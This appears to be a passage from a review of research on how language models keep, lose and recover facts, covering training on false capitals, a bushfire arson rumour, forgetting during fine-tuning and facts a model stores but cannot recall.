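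### Answering "Berlin" and choosing Paris

The clearest evidence that training a language model on a falsehood can leave the old fact in place comes from Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, using 1,000 statements for each country. Matched control models received the same training with the true capitals. When tested directly on the true capital against the false one, the models trained on false statements preferred the false one at least 95.8% of the time.

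Tian and Rizoiu then used the models' knowledge in a game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The correct answers for any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer does not change which city the rule picks. The model is not told that the questions are part of a game, and its training contained nothing like it. The table gives results for four of the eight models.

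| Model | False city preferred in the direct test | False city picked in the game | True capital picked in the game | True capital picked by the control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 21% | 34% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 13% | 62% | 88% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 96% | 6% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 3% | 88% | 96% |

Llama-3.1-8B preferred Berlin nearly every time in the direct test, yet its answers in the game pointed to the true capital on 88% of boards, so training cannot have replaced the old fact with the new one. The direct test used sentences much like those in the training text, so the model may have learned mainly how to complete such sentences. As in Bekerian and Bowers's slide experiment, a different test recovered an answer that had seemed lost.

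The game also provides something close to a modified test. Gemma-2-9B picked the true capital on about 71% of the boards where the rule did not pick the false city, compared with 91% for its control. The training may have weakened the old fact as well as adding a competing one. But a mixture of two intact memories could produce the same drop, because the rule can pick a third city when some of the model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

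False information also persisted after correction. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained the models on the true capitals, the models again answered correctly in direct tests, but their choices in the game did not fully recover. Someone who checked only the direct answers would have concluded that the retraining had erased the falsehood.

They found a similar pattern with a real rumour. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom they had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, a Qwen3.5 model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Models that no longer gave the number 183 still repeated the arrest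 story. Training on the misleading wording with the correct number, 24, also produced the claim. Asking only about the number would therefore be a poor test of whether the false account had gone.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Models can also lose old facts when they learn new ones that don't contradict them, as people do in experiments on retroactive interference. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a model that correctly answered 93% of questions about known facts outside its fine-tuning set. Its accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 points as it began to learn new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the fine-tuning included only facts the model already knew, so the new facts caused the loss.

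In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used invented biographies to test whether facts a model can no longer recall are gone or only harder to reach. They trained a transformer on two groups of people, A and B, until it recalled every fact, and then trained it only on new people whose details resembled those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. Because the model never saw group A again, the recovery must have come from information that had survived the collapse.

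They explained the collapse with a much simpler network. It represents the subject of each fact as

*k* = √α *μ* + √(1 − α) *e*,

where *μ* is the part that all subjects share, *e* is the part specific to one subject, and α is the weight of the shared part. When the network learns a new fact, it adjusts its response to everything that resembles the new subject. Because every subject contains *μ*, all the old facts move together, at a rate of roughly α times the average error on the new facts.

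This shared movement raises the scores of the kind of answer that the new facts have in common. With the invented scores for the three cities, it adds 4 to Rome and leaves Paris and Madrid unchanged, provided that the new answers are like Rome and not like the other two. Palit and colleagues found that in the simple network, even at the lowest point of the collapse, most facts about group A still had the correct answer ranked first among answers of its own kind. The network therefore passed the closest thing to a modified test in the work on changed weights.

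Recovery depends on normalization, a step that keeps each representation at a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared movement shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This does not hinder training early on, because the network has not yet learned the new facts individually. Once it has, the shared movement makes them harder to tell apart, so further training reduces it and the old facts can be recalled again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end, which is more likely than the earlier loss to be actual erasure.

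The explanation also worked in more realistic models. Subtracting the shared movement eliminated the collapse in a transformer trained on the biographies, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. But the new facts were about different people and did not contradict the old ones. Teaching a model a false capital of France changes the answer for the same subject, so the harmful changes specific to that fact may be much larger.

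### Facts a model stores but cannot produce

A language model can fail to retrieve a stored fact even without any false statement or retraining. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They adapted Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction between available and accessible memories. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the preceding text of the article, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

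GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% without working through the question at length. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as known only if the model passed all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four about 72% of the time.

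The reversed questions are better evidence of a problem with access. Models that correctly answered where the band Oasis played its first concert might fail to name the band that played its first concert at that venue. On multiple-choice versions, however, they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. Seeing the right answer among the options let them pick out a fact they could not produce, as it might for a witness with a blocked memory.

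Letting models reason at length before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped less reliably when the prompt contained a false statement. In experiments by Paraselli and colleagues, it raised the share of answers about named subjects that gave the stored fact by 4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11 in Gemma-3-12B, but lowered it by 30 in Ministral-3-8B. Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to retrieve the stored fact, but also to work out that the prompt calls for the false one.
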